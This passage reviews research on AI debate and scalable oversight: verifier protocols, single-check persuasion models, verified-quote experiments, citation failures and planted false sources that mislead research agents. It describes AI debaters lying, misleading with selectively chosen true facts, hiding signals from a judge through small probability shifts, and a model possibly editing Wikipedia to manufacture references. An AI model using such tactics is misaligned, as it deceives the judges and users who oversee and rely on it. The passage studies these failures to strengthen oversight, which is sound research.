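Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover commits to a list of answers and proves that the result follows from them. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the list must be false, so about 1/ε random checks give the verifier a good chance of finding a false answer. They consider robustness a natural requirement because human judgement is unreliable, and suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer.

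Suppose a prover claims that most of 6,000 papers support a drug when only a third do. The prover has to misreport more than a sixth of the papers, so a verifier who checks 26 at random has a better than 99 percent chance of exposing the lie. If 49 percent of the papers support the drug, the prover only has to misreport slightly more than one percent, and the verifier needs about 460 checks for the same chance.

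Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) made this approach more efficient in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Their verifier saves the AI model's state once its answers are fixed and returns the model to that state before each question. The model therefore can't adjust one reply to fit another, unless it can keep notes somewhere that the verifier does not reset. The researchers tested whether a six-pixel digit classifier, like the one Irving and colleagues used as a judge, would choose a certain digit for most of a large set of six-pixel views of an image. With up to 67 million views, the verifier typically needed 74 to 80 queries to the classifier, and its chance of accepting a false answer was below one in a trillion. But the researchers had selected images with a clear majority, for which ε was usually about 0.3. The method also requires the oracle to answer a repeated query the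 same way each time.

More checks are not always better when a person carries them out. Zhang and colleagues study a reviewer who rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the reviewer performs each check correctly 98 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, a true claim passes 26 checks 59 percent of the time and almost never passes 460.

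### Claims about unknown data

Sometimes the disputed fact is a pattern in data that the judge has not seen. For example, an AI system may claim that a rule predicts late passports with an error rate of 12 percent. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) examines how much data a verifier needs to check such a claim with help from a prover it doesn't trust. For some kinds of rule, the verifier needs far fewer examples than it would need to learn the rule itself. For others, it can use random examples even though the prover had to choose which cases to examine. The paper also shows that for one class of rules, checking takes nearly as many examples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes further cases in which the verifier uses much less data than the prover, although both have the same kind of access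 to it.

To measure an error rate to within η, the verifier can send the prover about 1/η² cases and ask for their true outcomes. The verifier has already collected about 1/η of these outcomes itself and uses them to test the prover's honesty, so the prover must not know which ones they are. For the passport rule and a precision of one percentage point, the prover supplies about 10,000 outcomes and the verifier collects about 100, ignoring constant factors.

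*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) summarises these numbers of observations and considers even 1/η too many when each observation requires an expensive experiment. Its example is a choice between two models that predict how proteins interact. To test one prediction, a laboratory may have to make and purify the proteins and then image them with an electron microscope. With two competing provers, at least one of them honest, the judge needs only one such test. The judge chooses a random sample of proteins and asks both provers for the true results. If they disagree, the judge tests one of the disputed cases and accepts all the results from the prover who was right about it.

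The provers still have to find out the other results. They can limit this work to proteins on which the two models disagree, since only those can show which model is better. If the judge will accept a model whose error rate is up to ten percent higher than the better model's, plus one percentage point, about 10,000 sampled proteins and 100 experiments by the provers are enough, again ignoring constant factors. If the judge won't allow the extra percentage point, the provers' work may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

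The judge must also be able to choose which protein to test. Canetti and colleagues prove that a judge who receives only random measured examples needs at least about 1/η of them, even with two provers. The single test must also be reliable, because if an honest laboratory made one mistake and the judge tests that protein, the judge will accept everything the dishonest prover reported.

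## Choosing which claims to check

When a protocol needs only one check, its rules determine which step to check, because a debater has to point to one or a random draw selects it. The judge of an ordinary debate in plain language gets less help. Alice and Bob might make thirty factual claims between them, and the judge might have time to look up two. Debaters who know this can lie where they expect no check, or draw attention to true claims that hardly matter.

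### Pixels that cannot lie

In the 2018 digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that could check only a few pixels, and the lying debater could choose which pixels to reveal but not alter them. Debate helped more with four pixels than with six. With four, it raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2 percent with random pixels to 85.2 percent, a gain of 37 points, compared with about 30 points with six.

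The liar had some advantages. Both debaters planned each move by simulating 10,000 continuations against the judge itself, so they could see how it would react. The liar also tried all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any of them worked. But it had to name its digit before anyone revealed a pixel. In a second version it named nothing, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The honest debater then won much less often:

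| Pixels | Liar names a digit in advance | Honest debater moves first | Honest debater moves last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |

Committing the liar to an answer helps because the honest debater then has to rule out only one alternative. If the liar has said the digit is an 8, it can't later argue from the same pixels that it is a 3. In debates about other facts, a designer can get some of this benefit by making both debaters state their full accounts before the judge checks anything.

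Most of the lies that still worked involved 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. A 5 looks much like an 8 with a piece missing, and the honest debater could not show the judge the gap. A judge who can check only what a document contains has the same problem when the dispute is about something the document leaves out.

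In the cat-and-dog game, Bob can reveal only one pixel, but it could be any pixel Alice describes, so she has to describe them all honestly. If he doesn't use his pixel to challenge a claim, he concedes it. Irving and colleagues therefore thought the only real limits were the length of the debate and the judge's understanding. They suggested a similar game about a hidden Wikipedia page, in which only one word can be revealed.

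The threat works only while Bob can still carry it out. If he uses his pixel on a claim that turns out to be true, Alice can lie about the others without being caught. Bob must also know the colour. This is safe to assume when both debaters can see the photograph, but if Alice cites a paper that Bob has never read, his silence may mean only that he doesn't know what is in it.

### More relevant facts than turns

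*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a judge who gets only true facts but not enough of them. In its "feature debates", the world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature, and each reveals one per round for N rounds. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how common each value is and updates them perfectly. A debater earns more the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief.

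Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters don't lie about individual features, because the judge can verify any one of them. If a debater lied, the opponent would point it out, the judge would check, and the liar would lose. Any remaining error comes from which true facts the debaters choose to reveal.

If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater has enough turns to reveal them all alone. If it depends on even one more, the error can reach its maximum in the worst case and can average half the maximum for some questions.

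Suppose that a passport will arrive in time only if four conditions hold. All four do, but each debater has only three turns, so Alice can establish only three of them. If the judge considers each condition very unlikely without evidence, the judge will still doubt the fourth and expect the passport to be late. Bob can therefore win with true but irrelevant statements, as long as he doesn't mention the fourth condition.

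Debate fails in another way when the question is whether an odd or even number of hidden coins show heads. If the coins are fair, the judge stays at 50 percent until someone reveals the last one. If the judge expects almost every coin to show tails but they all show heads, the judge switches confidently between odd and even with each coin revealed, so whoever speaks last wins.

Debaters can also waste each other's turns. Bob might reveal that a flood closed the passport office for a day. The judge now expects a delay until Alice shows that the staff caught up over the weekend. If her explanation takes three facts, she needs three turns to answer one of Bob's.

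Kovařík and Carey suggest running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the judge's final belief changes by δ, the error is at least δ/2 in one of the two orders, since the truth can't be closer than δ/2 to both beliefs. The digit experiment fits this advice, because moving last gave an advantage of 14 to 17 percentage points in the version where the judge did badly and about 3 points in the one where the judge did well. But a small difference doesn't prove that the judge is accurate. In the debate about four conditions, the judge reaches the same wrong answer whoever speaks first.

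The results are better when each fact is independent evidence for or against the answer. The judge can then add up the strengths of the facts, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds for the answer), and each debater presents its strongest facts first. Suppose the judge starts undecided, Alice has one fact of strength 3 and five of strength 1, and Bob has three of strength 2. All the evidence adds up to 8 − 6 = 2 in Alice's favour, or a probability of about 88 percent. After three rounds, though, Alice has shown 5 and Bob 6, so the judge gives her answer a probability of only 27 percent. Limited time favours a debater with a few strong facts over one with many weak ones. The judge can estimate how much is missing, because no remaining fact is stronger than the last one its side presented. Alice's last fact had a strength of 1, so a judge who knew she had three left would know they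 could add at most 3.

### One speaker and one check

Sometimes a judge has to assess a claim without an equally informed opponent to challenge it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out how to use a single check in that case. A speaker wants a listener to accept a request and knows two relevant values, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The request is justified if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, but the listener can check only one value. For example, an employer might have time to call only one of an applicant's two previous employers.

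If the listener ignores what the speaker says, the best plan is to look at x₁ and accept if it is at least 1/2. This gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. It is better to let the speaker choose which value to show, and to accept only if it is at least some threshold z. For thresholds of 1/2 or more, the listener can go wrong in two ways:

- The request is justified but both values are below z, so the listener refuses. The probability of this is (2z − 1)²/2.
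- The request is not justified but one value is at least z, so the listener accepts. The probability is (1 − z)²/2 for each value, or (1 − z)² altogether.

The total error is therefore

E(z) = (2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)².

Its slope is 6z − 4, which is zero at z = 2/3. The error there is 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6.

The threshold is above 1/2 because the speaker shows the higher of the two values. If the listener had picked a value at random and found 0.6, the request would be justified with probability 0.6. But if 0.6 is the higher value, the other lies between 0 and 0.6, and it reaches the necessary 0.4 only a third of the time. That probability rises to one half when the higher value is 2/3. A judge should likewise require stronger evidence when a debater has selected the fact than when the judge came across it at random.

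Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no rule can bring the probability of a mistake below 1/6. Their proof compares a speaker whose request is justified with two whose requests are not, one with the same x₁ as the first speaker and one with the same x₂. All three can say the same thing, so the listener either wrongly refuses the first speaker or accepts after checking one value, and would then wrongly accept the speaker who shares that value. The probabilities of a mistake for the three speakers must therefore add up to at least 1. The possible pairs of values contain enough separate trios of this kind that every rule has an overall error probability of at least 1/6.

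Checking a random value does not help with this request. If the speaker has to state both values and the listener checks one at random, a speaker with an unjustified request can lie about one value and succeed half the time, which brings the error back to a quarter. Random checks can help with other requests. Suppose there are three conditions, each equally likely to hold or not, and the request is justified if at least two hold. If the speaker names two and the listener checks one of them at random, the listener is wrong 3/16 of the time, compared with 1/4 under the best rule that doesn't use chance. With two values, if a share δ of requests is justified, refusing everyone gives an error of δ, and checking at random gives at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is never more than 1/3, so the listener can always keep the error to that level or below.

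### Letting the speaker set the odds

Under some conditions, one check can reveal everything. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) describes a firm that can test a job candidate in either mathematics or coding, but not both. The candidate has skill x in mathematics and y in coding, and wants the firm to believe that their sum is as high as possible. The firm asks for the ratio p = x/(x + y), then gives the mathematics test with probability p and the coding test otherwise. It can calculate the untested skill from the ratio and the test result.

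The candidate gains nothing on average by lying about the ratio. Suppose the skills are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.3 in coding, so the true ratio of mathematics to the total is 2/3, but the candidate reports 1/2. After a mathematics test, the firm believes that both skills are 0.6 and the total is 1.2. After a coding test, it believes that both are 0.3 and the total is 0.6. The two tests are equally likely, so the firm's estimate averages 0.9, which is the true total. The same is true for any other reported ratio, because understating a skill makes the other look better if the understated skill is tested, but also makes that test less likely.

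This is consistent with the error of 1/6 because the speakers have different incentives. Carroll and Egorov's candidate benefits from every small improvement in the firm's opinion, while Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker is either accepted or refused. If the firm hired only people with a total of at least 1, the same candidate would certainly fail by telling the truth but would have an even chance of getting the job by reporting 1/2. A debate that ends in a win or a loss creates the same incentive to gamble. A reward that rises gradually with the judge's estimate could let the judge learn more from one check, although the debater would also need to know its own case precisely.

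Carroll and Egorov show that no such scheme can reveal everything when the value of the whole depends on its weakest part. If the firm needs both skills, someone with one strong skill has much to gain by claiming two. To prevent this, the firm would always have to test both mathematics and coding, which it can't do with one test. The same applies to a speaker whose conclusion requires several facts to all be true.

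### Random audits and challenges

An opponent who knows the facts can solve the problem that a lone speaker creates. Suppose Alice has to state both x₁ and x₂, and Bob can tell the judge which one to check. An unjustified request then never succeeds, because at least one of Alice's values must be false and Bob will choose it, whereas a random check might miss it.

Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and playing honestly is worth v to Alice on average. She considers a lie that will win the debate if the judge doesn't check it and lose if the judge does. If the judge checks it with probability p, lying is worth

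(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

Alice does better by lying unless this is less than v, so to deter her the judge has to check with a probability above (1 − v)/2, which is her chance of losing if she is honest. If she would win 90 percent of debates honestly, v is 0.8 and the judge has to check more than 10 percent of the time. If she would win half of them honestly, the judge has to check more than half the time. If she is sure to lose honestly, the judge has to check every time to remove the gain from lying, and even then lying leaves her no worse off than honesty.

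A random audit of one claim in twenty has a 5 percent chance of checking any given lie, so it deters only debaters who would win more than 95 percent of the time without lying. If the opponent, Bob, recognises the lie in 90 percent of cases and uses the judge's one check on it, the check deters anyone who would win more than 10 percent of the time without lying. The advantage depends on what Bob knows. If he has learned the same false belief from the same training data, he will not object, whereas a random audit might still find the error. A judge with several checks could let Bob choose most of the claims and pick one or two at random.

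Designers can also reduce the incentive to lie by letting both debaters choose their answers, even if they choose the same one, as Irving and colleagues do. A debater who would be sure to lose with a false answer can then switch to the true one and have an even chance against an equally good opponent who also gives the true answer. Experiments that assign one debater a false answer remove that option, so that debater has no reason to avoid a lie the judge might miss.

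A heavier penalty would also reduce the amount of checking needed. If a debater loses 9 points instead of 1 for a lie that the judge catches, the threshold becomes (1 − v)/10, and checking slightly more than 20 percent of the time deters even a debater who is sure to lose. But a faulty check would then hurt honest debaters much more, and their opponents would gain more by leading the judge to misread a check.

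The order of the checks also matters, because a debater's answer to one question can influence what the judge asks next. In Zhang and colleagues' deployment scheme, acceptance depends only on passed checks, so each check's chance of passing a false claim must stay within a set limit whatever conversation came before it. A check that works well on random claims may exceed that limit on a claim the debater has steered the judge towards.

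### An experiment in which checking did harm

In April 2026, a researcher published a small experiment on debates in which the judge decided what to check. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents, including their politics, history and unresolved problems. Because the places were invented, no model could already know the facts. The researcher produced 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's. Answering it required combining several facts, such as how much iron the country had begun to produce and how much toll revenue the rival had lost.

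Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion adjustable parameters, debated each question, one for each answer. Both could read the description. They made three statements each, and the researcher ran three debates per question, 318 in all. The judge was either another copy of the same model or a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B. It saw only the debate, but could ask an oracle whether the description supported a particular assertion. The oracle was yet another copy of the 70B model, with instructions to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The same debates went to the judge with different numbers of queries, and the dishonest debater won this often:

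| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates only) | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few queries than with none. The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. In about 60 percent of the 70B judge's cases, it asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle rejected the statement. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", and the honest debater lost credibility.

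About 80 percent of the 8B judge's errors were of the other kind. The judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant claim the dishonest debater had made. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

The 70B judge's rise from 6 wrong verdicts to 28 with one query is hard to attribute to chance, even though three debates about the same question are not fully independent. The 8B judge's rise from 59 to 68 with one query could easily be chance, but its rise to 83 with two is stronger evidence. The perfect score with 20 queries is weak evidence, because a sample of 39 debates would contain no dishonest wins about one time in eight even if their true rate were still 5.3 percent.

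The most surprising result may be that the 70B judge was right 98 percent of the time with no access to the facts. If both debaters had argued as well as possible about something as arbitrary as the hidden coin, the judge would have done no better than guessing. The dishonest debaters evidently argued less well than that. In the sample debate that the researcher published, the dishonest debater conceded one of the other side's main points, that iron production had overtaken the earlier production of bronze, and merely called it misleading. Because the judge made so few errors, checks could raise its accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot. The experiment therefore can't show whether a few checks would help against a debater who lies well.

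Training might produce such debaters. The researcher only gave the models instructions and did not reward them for winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which describes models trained through debate, predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what they can do. A trained debater might learn to make the kind of true but irrelevant statement that misled the 8B judge.

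The two causes need different fixes. A better oracle would distinguish "the text doesn't mention this" from "this is false", and a judge could split a compound claim before asking about it, for example by checking the payment and the absence of a dispute separately. To address the other cause, the judge could decide before each query how a "yes" and a "no" would change the verdict, and skip the query if neither would. The opponent could also choose which claim to check, as in the theoretical protocols. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate, but its proof depends on debates constructed so that those few pieces decide the answer. The judges in the experiment had to find the decisive pieces themselves. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with these changes, so it is unclear how much they would help.

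Making claims easier to check can also backfire by changing what speakers say. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a speaker addressing a large audience whose members can each make an effort to verify the message. In this model, when verification becomes easier, the speaker does best by making the public message less informative. The model doesn't include an opponent who could supply the missing information.

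### True facts that mislead

A debater who cannot lie can still mislead by choosing which true statements to make. *JANUS* (2026) tests how far language models slant the facts they are given towards a goal. It draws on psychological research into "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. It also cites studies which found that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect what people conclude.

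*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measured how people's belief in a conspiracy theory changed after they talked to an AI system that argued for it. When restricted to true statements, the system still raised belief by about 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than without the restriction. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the system did not follow its instructions. In the rest, the effect was 64 percent as large as without the restriction. A system that argued against the theories under the same restriction lowered belief by about 11 points. The system arguing for the truth therefore had an advantage, but checking each statement would not have protected people who heard only the case for the conspiracy.

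In a debate, the opponent can supply what a misleading speaker leaves out. If Alice cites only the morning result of the caffeine experiment by Sherman and colleagues, a judge who looks it up will find it correct, but Bob can point to the afternoon result in the same paper. Irving and colleagues would tell judges to punish a debater if the opponent shows that they were misleading, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. They also worry that a judge may keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has discredited a different one. For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that the opponent can attack a piece only if the stated confidence is too high.

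Bob has a reason to supply missing facts only when they might change the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater who gives the right answer but uses the evidence to influence what the judge believes about something else. For example, Alice might correctly argue that a bridge is unsafe, but also want the judge to think that the owner neglected its maintenance. She could prove the danger with either a design fault or a rusted joint, and she picks the joint. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct, so the debate would pass a test of accuracy.

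Holland and colleagues give an example of how much one honest choice can convey. A searcher has to find any marked entry in a long list, and one half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other. If the searcher looks at random, anyone who sees which half the returned entry came from can guess which half has more with 75 percent accuracy. A searcher who secretly prefers one half can skew that guess while still returning only marked entries.

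They also analyse the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which Alice states a probability at each step and Bob can stop her if it is wrong. Alice can signal a hidden fact by shifting every probability slightly up or down. If the shift Δ is below 1/(16d), where d = 150K as before, her chance of winning hardly changes. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the judge could work out the whole fact. With K = 1, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so the signal would take millions of steps to become clear. In a debate of a few dozen statements, the choice between whole pieces of evidence is a much greater concern.

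Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting Bob object to a consistent drift over the last W steps as well as to an error in one step. The smallest drift he can prove shrinks with the square root of W, so a window of 100 steps makes the test ten times as sensitive, but the judge has to check all 100 steps instead of one. An honest Alice still wins at least 60 percent of the time when her claim is true, while an Alice who shifts her probabilities by more than the test allows wins less than one percent of the time.

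## Relying on documents and other people's word

The quickest way for a judge to check a claim is often to open a document. This confirms what the document says, but the judge can rarely find out whether it is correct without taking someone's word.

### What a verified quote proves

A verified quote is the simplest trusted channel. A debater marks a passage as a quotation, and a program searches for it in the judge's own copy of the document. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a program that labelled exact matches as verified and all other quotes as unverified, and they told the judge to trust only the verified ones. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter rule for GopherCite, a question-answering system from the AI company DeepMind.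 While quoting, the model could produce only text from the document. Without this restriction, after a short period of training, its quotes were exact about 75 percent of the time.

A match proves that the document contains those words in that order, but not that they mean the same thing there as they do alone. If an article contains the sentence "It is a myth that caffeine improves memory in everyone", Alice can quote the last five words and the software will verify them. Showing the judge the surrounding sentences prevents this trick, and Bob can also quote the rest of the sentence.

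Some claims can't be supported by quoting a passage. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was an AI researcher. Few documents would state this, but in a debate Alice can assert it and leave Bob to quote a counterexample. A single counterexample would not refute a claim about proportions, such as their example that fewer than 30 percent of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". The debaters would have to narrow that dispute by halving the set of articles.

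The debaters must also be unable to change the document. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) warns that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behaviour if the model happened to try it. The WebGPT system could only send search queries and follow links. A designer can also accept quotes only from copies saved before anyone asked the question.

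### The hidden-story experiments

In 2023 and 2024, three research groups tested whether quotes of this kind let a judge answer questions about a text the judge had not read. All three used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Many of the texts are little-known science fiction stories, so a judge can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. Each debater had to defend one of two answers, only one of which was correct. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes from a story that averaged 27,700 characters. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. If the judge gave the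 correct answer a probability p after asking for t more rounds, the score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge lost only 0.15 points for being 90 percent sure of the right answer, but 3.3 points for being 90 percent sure of the wrong one. The second term in the score discouraged the judge from letting the debate run until the debaters had revealed the whole story.

The judges were right in 84 percent of the 154 debates. For comparison, the researchers ran 96 sessions in which the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges were right in 74 percent of these, and advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived them 40 percent of the time. The difference in accuracy between the debates and the adviser sessions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The debaters revealed 3.5 percent of the story on average and the advisers 5.8 percent, so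 the judges did better in debates while seeing less of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, even if no quote supports it. When the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage.

Khan and colleagues did find an advantage with language models. Their debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds, and both people and models judged them.

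| What the judge saw | Model judge correct | Human judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters could present to a model judge. The judge did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote, because lying was then easier. It did best with quotes alone, so adding arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. They kept the arguments because they make a debate easier for people to follow. They also noticed that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite their instructions, so having the software delete such quotes before the judge sees them would be safer.

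In both studies, judges often reached the wrong verdict because the honest debater chose evidence poorly. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest debater had left out something important from the story. Better debaters might therefore raise accuracy. Bowman reports an early sign of this from the AI company Anthropic, where a judge's accuracy on the same kind of question rose from 73 to 78 percent as researchers trained the debaters to win.

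In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of questions. They used nine tasks, three of which hid an article from the judge. On those three, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than without one, but all of them did better still when they could read the article. On the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics and science with nothing hidden, debate had little or no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. So debate seems to have helped here mainly by getting information to a judge who lacked it. Reading the whole document is the better option when the judge has time.

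Unlike real documents, the stories couldn't be wrong about the events they described. If a story contains the sentence "The captain died on Mars", then the captain died on Mars. If a newspaper prints the same sentence about a real astronaut, a verified quote proves only that the newspaper printed it. Khan and colleagues recognised that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, since otherwise a liar could invent another story. They expected useful debates to quote "trusted sources or data", but their experiment could not show how a judge should decide which sources to trust. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of work, Michael (2024) also cautioned that the positive results came from a single domain.

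### When the source may be wrong

WebGPT and GopherCite took their evidence from the open web, where pages can be wrong. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search with Bing, open pages and save passages as references before writing an answer. Nakano and colleagues asked paid raters to compare pairs of answers and judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They did not require raters to research whether the claims were true, because that would have been difficult and subjective. In 56 percent of comparisons, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

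GopherCite passed each question to Google and gave a short answer with one quote. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it. On two sets of ordinary questions, 80 percent and 67 percent of the answers passed both tests. When the system declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90 and 80 percent.

The results were very different on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3 percent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4 percent were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotes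 were genuine. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer about Red Bull would have been harder to support, because hardly any pages explain that the drink does not give people wings.

WebGPT did better on the same test, with 75 percent of its answers true, but it sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. One answer cited support for the idea that people can make a wish come true by thinking about it.

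Both groups warned that selected evidence can mislead. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't reflect the evidence fairly. They added that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so people may rely on it too much. Menick and colleagues described a model citing a study to a reader who doesn't know that others have failed to replicate it. They did not think a list of approved sources would solve the problem, because even Wikipedia has errors and no list would cover every claim.

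Both suggested debate as a remedy, since an opponent could quote the failed replications. The judge would then know that the sources disagree, but would still have to decide which to believe.

### Citations and planted pages since 2025

AI systems now search far more widely than WebGPT did, but many of their citations still don't support the claims attached to them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of research reports in which the share of accurate citations ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. In a 2026 benchmark, the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality, although the two tests measured different things. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports by 14 models. Nearly all had working links to relevant pages, but factual accuracy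 was the weakest of the three qualities measured, and accuracy fell when the models searched more.

Similar problems affect ordinary searches. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found them all bad at citing news. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. At that rate, if errors were independent, a summary with ten claims would have about a 69 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Verified quotes would help because readers could check each claim against the passage quoted beside it.

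They would not help against a false page, because the page does contain the words a debater quotes from it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote 5,933 documents supporting false conclusions and fed them to AI research agents, which search, read and write a report over many steps. How often the agents adopted a false conclusion depended on the document's style and how authoritative it looked, while its rank in the search results mattered little. Other models consistently identified the same documents as misleading when asked to check them, but the agents still accepted some during long investigations. Checks before or after the research reduced the problem but did not remove it.

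*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a related failure in a set of 100 tasks, each with an ordinary-looking false document planted among the sources. The agents often found the true records but accepted the false document's ready-made answer instead of working out the answer from the records. Telling them to verify their findings only partly helped. An opposing debater might help more, because it would have a reason to show the judge the true record, but the experiment did not include one. For tests with scholarly sources, *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) provides 4,281 fake papers, written at three levels of plausibility, that researchers can insert into a network of 9,878 real ones.

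People have also planted falsehoods on the live web. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about a concept they had invented on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four of the tools cited it within a week. The tools did not pick up most of the other topics the researchers tried. An invented concept may be an easy case because no other page contradicts it. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to call him a champion hot dog eater. It also reports a test of shopping questions in which risky websites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's.

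A source can also mislead readers about who is behind it. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sources. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots election questions and found that 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site designed to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A verified quote from one of these sites would show a judge what the site had published, but not that a political network had paid for it.

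### Why a judge has to trust someone

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that even experts can't work by believing only what they have checked themselves, as a judge might want to do. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so each had to believe what some of the others reported. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows the result. He thought it was often more rational for a layperson to rely on an expert than to think the matter through alone, provided the layperson had good reason to believe that the expert had good reasons for their view.

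Philosophers disagree about how much reason a listener needs to believe a report. David Hume argued in 1748 that people are justified in believing testimony because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. On this view, which philosophers now call reductionism, a listener needs reasons to believe a report that don't themselves rest on someone's word. Thomas Reid disagreed in 1764. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that a listener may accept a report unless there is a reason to doubt it. He observed that children believe most readily when they have the least experience to reason from.

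In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady strengthened the case against Hume by arguing that nobody has personally compared enough reports with the facts to establish that testimony is reliable, and that most of what people know about its reliability came from other people. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker defended a stricter standard, under which a listener should at least watch the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, because speakers have many motives to deceive and can be mistaken in many ways.

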